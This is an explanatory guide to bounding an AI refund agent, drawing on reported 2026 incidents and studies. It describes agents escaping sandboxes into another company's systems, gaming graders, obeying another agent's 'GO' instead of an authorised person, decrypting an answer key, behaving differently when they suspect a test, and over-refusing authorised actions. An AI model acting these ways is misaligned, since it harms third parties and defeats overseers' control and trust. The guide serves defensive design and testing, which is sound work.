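| Does the photo show the damage, on a refund up to $100? | Classifier | There are about 950 a week, and a mistake costs about $40 |
| Is a refund over $100 justified? | Person | There are only about 50 a week, and a mistake costs about $600 |
| What did "put this right" mean? | The clerk who wrote it | Nobody else knows |

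The timing of a question affects how useful the answer is. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested ways of confirming an agent's work on long tasks with 48 people. Asking at intermediate points cut the time to finish by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. People had disliked confirming everything at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the later steps. The refund agent should therefore ask about a doubtful photo before it works out the refund and drafts the email.

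Fifty large refunds a week come to about ten per working day, few enough for a clerk to examine each one. The approval screen should show the photo, the courier's record and the amount before the agent's recommendation, so the clerk can form a view of the claim first.

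## Getting the agent to stop at a boundary

When the refund program refuses a payment, the agent still has a claim to settle. It might ask for a smaller amount or pass the claim to staff, but it might also look for another way to give the customer money. Davidovich and colleagues found that agents rarely gave up when a sandbox policy blocked their usual method. So an owner who adds barriers also has to make stopping a reasonable choice for the agent.

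### Why a blocked agent looks for another route

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests left their test environment and entered another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to the models' training and partly to the tests.

Developers train agents partly by setting them tasks and rewarding success. If the grader checks only the result, an agent that breaks a limit and finishes scores better than one that stops. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July incident.

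It was especially common when a tool or connection the agent expected was missing or not working. Agents learn to work around faults, and a refusal with no explanation can look like a fault. "Access denied" might mean a mistyped password, an outage or a deliberate limit, and only the last is a reason to stop.

An agent may also have no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some may have been very hard rather than impossible, but the agents kept trying either way. In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi criticises OpenAI for also setting impossible tasks in training without checking them, and for not rewarding models for pointing out the problem. At AISI, too, a faulty prompt led agents to think they couldn't finish within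 the rules.

The longer OpenAI let the agents work, the more likely they were to join in. Most had already got the answer to their task by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check their method. Many carried on for days. OpenAI's grader did not check the method, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

Some agents declined to take part and left because they judged what the others were doing unethical. Another agent paused because it doubted that its plan was authorised, but resumed when a fellow agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The shop can guard against this by having staff send approvals directly to the refund program, so that a customer can't get a refund approved by writing "your manager has agreed to this".

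OpenAI had run the tests without the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents receive. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding both could cut the models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold. OpenAI added them together, so the experiments don't show how much each contributed. The remaining risk also depends on the starting rate. A 100-fold cut would reduce a rate of 50% to 0.5%, or five runs in every 1,000.

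Agents have also worked around restrictions in less extreme settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude reached data behind a fee or an access token, or got round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

### The Siren evaluation

Anthropic built a test called Siren to find out what agents do when a barrier is weak. It gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help to finish the task (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Examples include files, credentials and imitation internet services (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*). Nobody tells the agent that it may leave. A second,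 stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one so that the agent can't affect real systems.

The test combines 26 weakened sandboxes with different tasks and pressures to make more than 1,700 scenarios. Anthropic ran six models through them without the safeguards that come with its products. It measured whether the model got or tried to get outside the sandbox, whether it used what it found there, and whether that use was misaligned, meaning that no reasonable reading of the task allowed it.

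The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate set of more than 1,800 escape scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

How reassuring this is depends on what lies outside the boundary. A coding agent that notices it can get past the boundary but leaves what is there alone may have done no harm. But if the refund agent opens a neighbour's order, it has already breached the neighbour's privacy, whatever it does next. For private data, the 21–32% figure is more relevant.

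### Which remedies worked

Anthropic's simplest remedy was to name the type of sandbox in the agent's instructions and add six rules about its limits. One was to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". According to Faisal, this made the six models between 68% and 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. 杨 (2026) notes in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report on the test, that the rate for the newest models fell to about 2% or less.

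Removing some of the original instructions also helped. Some scenarios gave the agent wide powers on its computer, or asked it to search thoroughly and report where it had looked. Removing that wording lowered the rate of reaching outside the boundary by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six points.

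A deadline may matter less than whether the agent is allowed to stop. This could explain why deadlines had only a small effect, while pressure to finish led to more violations in *Unfinished-Bench*, which also sent agents back to work when they stopped early. The shop should be at least as careful with an open-ended instruction like "do whatever you need to find the order" as with a deadline like "clear the queue by Friday".

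Anthropic also gave the agents a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, so an agent that found one could respond without exploiting it or abandoning the task. The tool lowered the rate at which agents reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points.

The remaining remedy was auto mode, which checks actions before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96–100% of the misaligned cases when Anthropic replayed them. It may block a smaller share of new cases, since Anthropic used Siren both to tune auto mode and to test it. A replay also can't show what a live agent would have tried after being blocked.

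With all three remedies, the models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. A zero in a test of this size doesn't rule out rare failures. Even if all 1,700 scenarios were independent, a model with a true failure rate of almost two in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. The real uncertainty is larger because the scenarios share only 26 sandboxes.

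### When the model suspects a test

According to *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), Anthropic itself says that newer models may have behaved better partly because they suspected a test. If so, they might behave worse in ordinary use.

Suppose a model never misuses outside material when it suspects a test, and does so at a rate r when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share a of the scenarios, the measured rate is

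m = (1 − a) × r.

If the measured rate is 1%, and the rate is zero when the model suspects a test, then a model that suspects a test half the time has a rate of 2% the rest of the time. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, that rate is 10%. So a model's suspicion that it is being tested could hide a good deal of risk.

Test awareness is less likely to explain the whole improvement. For awareness alone to cut the rate from Mythos 5's 25.8% to 1%, the newer model would have to suspect a test in about 96% of scenarios, even if Mythos 5 never suspected one. A model that suspected tests that often and tried to look safe would probably also reach outside less than a fifth of the time, unless it thought that looking was harmless.

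Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse, as when Mythos 5 said the real internet was simulated and carried on. A model with this suspicion may take risks in a test that it wouldn't take with a real customer's money, or it may risk a real customer's money because it thinks the customer is fake.

The results for the remedies are somewhat more reliable than the comparison between generations, because Anthropic compared each model with itself. But six explicit rules about a sandbox might signal to a model that the task is a test of whether it follows them. Anthropic says Siren's figures don't predict how often agents misbehave in real use.

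### Writing limits and refusals

The shop can apply the first remedy by putting something like this in the agent's instructions:

*You may read the order on this claim, request a refund on it, send a standard email or pass the claim to staff. Do not give the customer money or credit in any other way, because the shop could then pay twice for the same damage. If a claim needs something you don't have, stop and pass it to staff. A claim you pass on for a good reason counts as properly handled.*

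Explaining the reason for a limit helps the agent avoid workarounds that the shop forgot to mention. An agent that knows only that it can't use store credit might try a discount code instead. If it knows the shop is trying to avoid paying twice, it has grounds to rule out both. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise stopped getting round the airline's ticket policy once it knew what the policy was meant to prevent.

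The limits should also be written as instructions rather than descriptions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the barrier fails. If a description is wrong, as it was in Anthropic's own incidents, an agent that finds a connection it supposedly doesn't have may conclude that the connection isn't real.

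Anthropic's replays with Mythos 5 showed that instructions given at the start of a task can lose their effect within a few turns. The refusal an agent receives when an action is blocked is better timed, because it arrives as the agent is choosing what to do next. It should include the reason for the block, whether trying again could help, and what the agent may do instead.

| Situation | Message to the agent | Permitted next step |
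|---|---|---|
| A second $90 refund on the $150 lamp | The total would be $180, and the customer paid $150. This is a fixed limit. | Ask staff to approve up to $60 |
| The payment company is offline | This is a temporary fault, not a refusal. | Try once more in ten minutes, then pass to staff |
| The customer has closed the original card | The refund can't go through, and no other payment method is allowed. | Pass to staff |
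| The customer asks about someone else's order | This claim covers only the order the customer selected. | Continue with that order |

The agent should repeat the request in the situation in the second row, but not in the others. If the error message were only "payment failed", the agent would have to guess whether to try again.

A refusal can also reveal too much. If the program explains that a claim looks fraudulent because of the delivery address, the agent may repeat this to the customer, who can then use another address next time. The agent only needs to know that staff must look at the claim. The refusal also shouldn't quote the customer's text, since the customer could plant instructions in it that would then appear to the agent to come from the shop's software.

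The evidence is weaker for informative refusals than for clear instructions. Reddy and colleagues didn't test refusals without an explanation, and Siren's rules were in the prompt from the start. But the messages are easy to write, and the refund program already has the facts to put in them.

### Giving the agent somewhere to stop

A way to stop works only if the surrounding software accepts it. When Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise, the software didn't. In the shop, passing a claim to staff should close it for the agent. If the software reopens every unpaid claim and sends it back, the agent will face the same obstacle again after another failed attempt.

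The shop can give the agent a separate way to report problems. An agent that notices it can open other customers' orders could report this and then carry on with the lamp. Staff should reward the report by fixing the fault in the shop's systems, and should not count the report against the agent's performance.

Many impossible claims are predictable. Anthropic tells its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline. thezvi suggests trying each training task on a released model first and examining any that it never solves. Before the shop opens a claim, a program can check that the order exists, the payment company is online and the original card can still receive money. If any check fails, the claim should go straight to staff.

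Some impossible claims will still get through, so the shop should also limit how long the agent can try. A normal claim takes about five tool calls. If the software passes a claim to staff after 20 calls, the agent can't keep looking indefinitely for a way round the refund limit. The software enforces this cutoff, which addresses OpenAI's finding that the risk rose with the length of the attempt.

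Making it easy for the agent to stop creates extra work for staff. If the agent passed 300 of the week's 1,000 claims to staff and each took five minutes, the shop would pay $750 a week for that work. Staff should check a sample of these claims. If the agent could have settled most of them, its instructions probably make passing a claim to staff sound like the safe answer to any difficulty.

### Rewarding honest stopping in training

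Developers face the same problem when they decide what to reward. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task, s for stopping honestly and −c if the grader catches it cheating, which happens with probability q. If cheating otherwise always works, its average score is

(1 − q) − qc.

If the grader catches half of all cheating but only gives it no points, then q is 0.5 and c is 0, so cheating earns 0.5 on average. Stopping must be worth more than that. But if stopping is worth 0.6, the agent does better by stopping on any task that it has less than a 60% chance of solving honestly. With a penalty of 1 for getting caught, cheating earns zero on average. A reward of 0.1 for stopping is then enough, and the agent still has a reason to try hard tasks.

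A penalty is risky because the agent can also improve its score by becoming harder to catch. When Anthropic added a classifier to detect escape attempts during training, it modified the version it uses elsewhere to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

Developers can also reward an agent for stopping only when stopping is correct, which requires knowing which tasks are broken. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building training tasks in which models must distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and others in which they must stay within their permissions even if they find exposed credentials or other agents try to persuade them otherwise. It is adding material on unauthorised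 access and destructive actions to earlier stages of training.

Anthropic has concentrated on removing tasks that reward cheating. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as being broken or offering rewards that models could game. It reinstated the flagged tasks only after repairing them. But human reviewers had mistaken some of the automated warnings for false alarms.

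To test whether training on tasks that allow cheating causes harm, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of them. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training didn't misbehave to the same degree, which is good evidence that the training caused the difference. Because the experiment used a high concentration of these tasks, it can't show how much harm a few would do in a normal training run.

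Rewarding honesty can go wrong too. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding, among other problems, that the model was adding excessive disclaimers because they earned a reward meant for honesty. A reward for stopping could similarly produce an agent that declares every awkward task impossible. Even training that works as intended can make an agent less useful, as Anthropic's staff found with the version of Mythos 5 trained to accept failure.

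According to 杨, Anthropic hasn't fully established why its newer models misused outside material less often in Siren, but it thinks training on boundaries, through both examples and practice tasks, may have helped.

### Whether this is just trust again

A fair objection is that all these measures depend on the agent's cooperation, so they bring back the trust that enforced limits were supposed to replace. Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support that conclusion, because Anthropic had weakened every sandbox on purpose. 杨 reports that Anthropic says these measures are no substitute for configuring and repairing the sandbox properly.

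The agent's cooperation is still useful because no barrier is perfect, and each attempt to get round one is another chance to find a flaw. Suppose the refund agent meets a limit 200 times a week, looks for a way round it a quarter of the time, and succeeds in one search in 1,000. With 50 searches a week, the chance of at least one success is about 5%. If clear instructions and a way to stop reduce the searches to 2% of the times it meets the limit, it makes only four a week and the chance falls to about 0.4%, even though the limit itself is no stronger.

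The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that the agent is trying to serve the shop. At OpenAI, agents shared what they found, so one success led to others. An attacker who hijacks the agent through prompt injection could make it ignore the polite refusal and the reporting tool. The shop would then depend entirely on the missing credentials, the refund program and the $15,000 in the account.

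Reports from a cooperative agent can strengthen those limits. If the agent reports that the discount-code system accepts its requests, staff can remove its access the same day, so that a later agent that would have used the codes won't be able to.

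## Testing the boundary and revising it

Once staff have cut the agent off from the discount-code system, they need to check that it can no longer reach that system and that honest customers can still get refunds, because a new limit can block legitimate ones without anyone noticing.

### Measuring safety and usefulness together

An agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. Suppose the shop tries three setups on 200 old claims. The agent should settle 150 of them, and the other 50 tempt it to do something forbidden, such as refunding more than the price paid. The results might look like this:

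| Setup | Forbidden actions completed | Legitimate claims settled | Legitimate claims blocked by mistake | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes everything to staff | 0 | 0 | 150 | 33 hours |
| Agent with no limits | 12 | 141 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Agent with the shop's limits | 1 | 135 | 9 | 5 hours |

The agent with no limits does best on three of the four measures, and the agent that passes everything on does best on the fourth, so the setup the shop should use doesn't come first on any of them.

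Yang and colleagues' tests of three coding agents show the same problem. When each request stated its limits, none of the agents attempted an unauthorised action, so they did equally well on that measure. But 99% of Codex's tasks ended in the right state, compared with 94% of Claude Code's and only 49% of Qwen Code's. Qwen Code did worse partly because it kept attempting writes that its checks blocked.

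Counting only finished tasks is misleading in the other direction. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks compare an agent's work with a reference answer, so they can't detect when an agent does the job but also deletes something it had no permission to touch. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) introduced a measure called completion under policy, which counts a success only if the agent broke no rule along the way. Fewer than two-thirds of the successes in its tests met this standard, though the agents were early ones.

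A combined score is useful for comparing setups, but it doesn't show the owner what to fix. Serdar and Mertayak (2026) note in *SteerBench-Work* that completion under policy gives an agent that wrongly declines a task the same zero as one that crashes. Their benchmark describes 106 moments just before an agent acts, and a model has to decide whether the action should go ahead or wait for review. It counts actions wrongly allowed separately from actions wrongly held. A model that always waits makes no unsafe decisions and still gets 47.2% of the answers right.

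Across 30 configurations, the models wrongly held up 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones. In one case, a bank's agent tried to raise a customer's credit limit after signed fairness checks, and all 30 configurations blocked it.

These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, whose checkers let through most unauthorised actions. The results probably differ because Serdar and Mertayak gave the models evidence that settled the question, while most of the unauthorised actions in the other study broke unstated rules. Serdar and Mertayak also acknowledge that their authorised cases may have been harder to judge, and that a model reading about an action may behave differently from one working in a live system. The shop should test its agent on both well-documented and vague claims, because it may be too strict with one kind and too lax with the other.

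### How little a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

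If a guardrail has no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, the 95% upper bound. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, an owner needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Few tests are that large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful answers from models. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score on it gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on a set of 313 prompts.

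The shop's agent makes 30,000 tool calls in six weeks, but a call counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on its report of none. Checking each call for two minutes would take staff 1,000 hours and cost $30,000. If they catch only half the mistakes, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and they need 60,000 calls to bring it back down.

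A reported rate of 0% means little without the number of trials, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out. Even when that number is reported, the trials may not be independent.

### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs measured how well coding agents resisted prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test but didn't see the 72 scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times against each model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

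If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound for each model would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent, because a model that resists the first by recognising the trick will probably resist the other nine. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how the effective sample size ranges from the number of attempts, when results within a group are unrelated, to the number of groups, when they are perfectly correlated. The groups here are the 72 scenarios, so with perfect correlation the upper bound would be 3/72, or about 4%.

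The right figure is probably somewhere in between. A common approximation for the number of independent attempts is the total number of attempts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ (rho) is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. With ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 379 independent ones, which gives a bound of 0.8%.

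The test also shows very little about what auto mode adds. With the permission checks switched off, the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to prevent. The benefit of a checker was easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

The bound also doesn't cover attacks unlike those in the test. In late August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. This is compatible with 720 failed attempts, because a bound of 0.4% or 4% applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the 72 scenarios. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns against treating statistical certificates for agents as unconditional safety claims, because they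 depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker who fails can try again, so the success rate for a single attempt understates the danger. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt between them, they succeeded 5–6% of the time.

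Newer models show the same pattern. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) cites attack success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower actual rate of 20.0% suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeating an attack helps much in only some of them.

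Suppose 20 people a year make a determined effort to hijack the refund agent, and each has a 5.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.945^20, or about 68%. The shop can reduce this without a better model by limiting the number of attempts. If a claim goes to staff after the customer's third message, each attacker's chance falls to about 0.3%, assuming all three messages are equally likely to work, and the chance of at least one success in a year falls to about 6%. An attacker could make more attempts by opening more claims, but would need another order for each one.

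### Tests the designer hasn't seen

If an owner fixes every failure in a test and reruns it, the score will improve even if the fixes work only on those cases. A held-out test avoids this by using cases that the people making the fixes have never seen.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test auto mode. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that got through, with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

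Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so it may slightly understate the miss rate on unseen attacks. If auto mode had originally missed 12 of every 100 held-out attacks, catching half of those would leave six misses, and newly missing 2% of the other 88 would add nearly two, for a miss rate of about 8%, still a real improvement on unseen attacks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't show whether false alarms also rose, so it is hard to judge the tradeoff. The attacks were also designed to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

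The shop could set aside 100 of its old claims and keep them from whoever writes the rules. It should use them sparingly, because each time someone revises a rule after seeing the results, the claims become a slightly weaker test of the rules. The expected answers should also be stored where the agent can't reach them. Anthropic has seen a Claude model work out which benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. Even with these precautions, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real customer.

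### How limits loosen

A boundary that passes every test can be much weaker months later because people have added exceptions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some kind of command without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs that can run whatever code the agent writes, which has practically the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

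Some of these users may have had good reason to turn the prompts off, such as running the agent in a well-isolated sandbox. But many probably made each exception to get through one tedious stretch of work and never removed it. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of approval requests that they were drifting towards bypassing the checks altogether.

Auto mode deals with part of this problem by ignoring any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but the rule stays in the settings file and applies again when the user switches to another mode. It is better to give exceptions an end date. If the shop lets the agent refund postage during a courier strike, the permission should expire after two weeks unless someone renews it.

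A limit can also become inadequate without anyone changing it. AISI had judged that the benefits of giving its test agents open internet access outweighed the risks, and that judgment may have been reasonable for earlier models. After its agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026, AISI admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

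### When to review the limits

The shop should therefore decide in advance what will trigger a review:

| Change | Why the old tests may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| A new model | It may find routes the old one missed, or refuse more legitimate claims |
| A new tool, or an update to an existing one | The agent can do things that no test included |
| A new kind of data | A leak could do more harm, and there may be more people who want the data |
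| New instructions | The agent may have depended on a sentence that someone removed |
| More errors, blocks or work for staff | Customers or the agent may have started behaving differently |
| Six months without a review | Suppliers, staff and exceptions change gradually |

A model that resists attacks in one setting can be easy to attack in another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. If the shop gives its agent a web browser, it can infer very little about the new risk from its earlier results with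 the refund tool.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change what an agent does. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it had permission to do. When the researchers removed that statement, it took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs. An employee who shortens the refund agent's instructions to save money could likewise cause it to take actions nobody requested.

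Anthropic warns that a tool running on someone else's server can change after the owner has approved it. The shop should ask its suppliers to announce updates, and should rerun a short set of tests every week in case they don't. Apollo Research likewise expects to retest monitors periodically, and writes in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) that a new version of the monitor or an increase in the risk from new models would trigger another round.

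### What evidence justifies more freedom

A common approach is to let an agent act alone after a run of approved actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that under a rule requiring ten clean approvals, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. It also points out that this rate applies while people review the agent's actions, but the owner needs to know the rate after review stops, when customers may make more false claims.

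Suppose the shop is thinking of raising its approval threshold from $100 to $150. A review costs $1, and reviewers catch half the mistakes. On a $150 refund, review is worth its cost if more than about 1.3% of refunds are wrong, since 0.013 × 0.5 × $150 is about $1. To show that the error rate is lower than that, the shop needs about 225 cases with no errors (3/225 ≈ 1.3%). Staff could carefully recheck old claims, which would take ten minutes and cost $5 per claim, for a total of $1,125.

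If only five refunds a week fall between $100 and $150, the higher threshold would save $5 a week. The savings would take more than four years to cover the cost of the evidence, so the shop should keep its current threshold.

If the agent wrote all 1,000 email replies a week in its own words, reviewing them would cost about $1,000. After three weeks without a mistake, the shop would have 3,000 clean replies and an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. At that rate, the agent could still send one false promise or private address every week. The shop therefore has to decide how many failures a year it can tolerate before deciding how much evidence to collect.

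If the evidence is good enough, the shop should loosen the limit in steps. It could let the agent send one type of free-text reply without approval and check a random tenth of them, with full review resuming automatically after a month unless someone decides to continue the trial. The trial would also provide the first evidence of how the agent and the shop's customers behave when review is rare.

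### Who may change the rules

Any clerk should be able to tighten a limit or stop the agent immediately. The shop should require two people to approve loosening a limit. One of them should be responsible for the losses, and neither should be under pressure to clear the refund queue that day. They should record the reason, the test results and an expiry date. Anthropic lets organisations set Claude Code's starting mode centrally or turn auto mode off for everyone.

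The agent should be able to give up permissions but never to add them. Let P₀ be the permissions that people approved, and P₁, P₂ and so on the agent's permissions after each change it makes. If it can only remove permissions, then

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

where ⊇ means "contains". However many changes the agent makes, and whatever its reasons, it can never have more access than people gave it. If it can add even one permission by itself, this guarantee disappears, because a confused or hijacked agent could add the one that does the damage.

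The same applies to files the agent can edit. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings file contains a setting to start sessions with the checks off, the session starts with manual approval instead.

Narrowing has risks too. A customer's message could trick the agent into giving up access to the courier's records, after which it would have to pass every claim to staff. The shop can limit the damage by restoring the approved permissions at the start of the next claim. It also has to define narrowing carefully, so that not every removal counts. Deleting an entry from a list of banned actions lets the agent do more, and switching off its own logging lets it act unobserved.

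The agent can still ask for more access. If it reports that 30 customers a week are asking for refunds on postage, staff may decide to change the rule. They should check the number in the shop's own records first.

### Stopping the agent

After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI introduced automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous or misaligned. In the most severe cases, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring tools are designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause.

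Detection can take much longer than the response. At AISI, the agents' activity began on 25 July and security staff noticed it on 28 July, but they ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's agents were running code on the other company's servers by 11 July, eight days before the alert that led to their discovery. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitors during the investigation using hindsight from the incident, so this isn't a held-out test.

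Half an hour is too slow for the refund agent, which could spend the day's $15,000 in minutes. The shop pays out about $400 an hour on average, so the refund program could pause all refunds automatically if the total for an hour reached $3,000. Pausing before investigating makes sense because a false alarm that took 30 minutes to clear would delay about three claims, while stopping a real problem could save up to $12,000. OpenAI is also working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

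Not every alert should stop the agent. If the agent's action classifier produced 20 false alarms a week and each one stopped the agent, staff would soon disable the alarm. An ordinary block can go into a weekly report, and a run of blocks on one claim can send that claim to a clerk. All refunds should stop only when there are signs of a wider failure, such as access to another customer's order.

The pause has to work without the agent's cooperation. The shop can cancel the agent's credentials and have the refund program refuse new requests. Payments in progress should either finish or fail completely, so that staff don't refund a customer twice.

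### Recovery and restarting

Cancelling one credential may not be enough if the agent or an attacker has copied others. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

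The refund shop would then need to list everything the agent had done since its last known good action. Staff can correct records and contact customers who received the wrong amount, but they may not be able to recover the money. If the agent exposed someone's address, the shop should tell that person even if nobody has complained.

Restarting agents too early can let the same failure happen again. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after its agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and allowed the tests to resume. In late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the leaders of the response didn't know how significant this was. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to do both. OpenAI is now setting clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern,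 who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Before the shop restarts the refund agent, someone who wasn't responsible for the fix should confirm that the shop knows what went wrong. Staff should add the failed claim to the permanent tests and run all 200 old claims again, since a hurried repair may block honest customers. The shop could then restart the agent with $1,000 in the refund account and return to $15,000 after it has worked properly for a few days.
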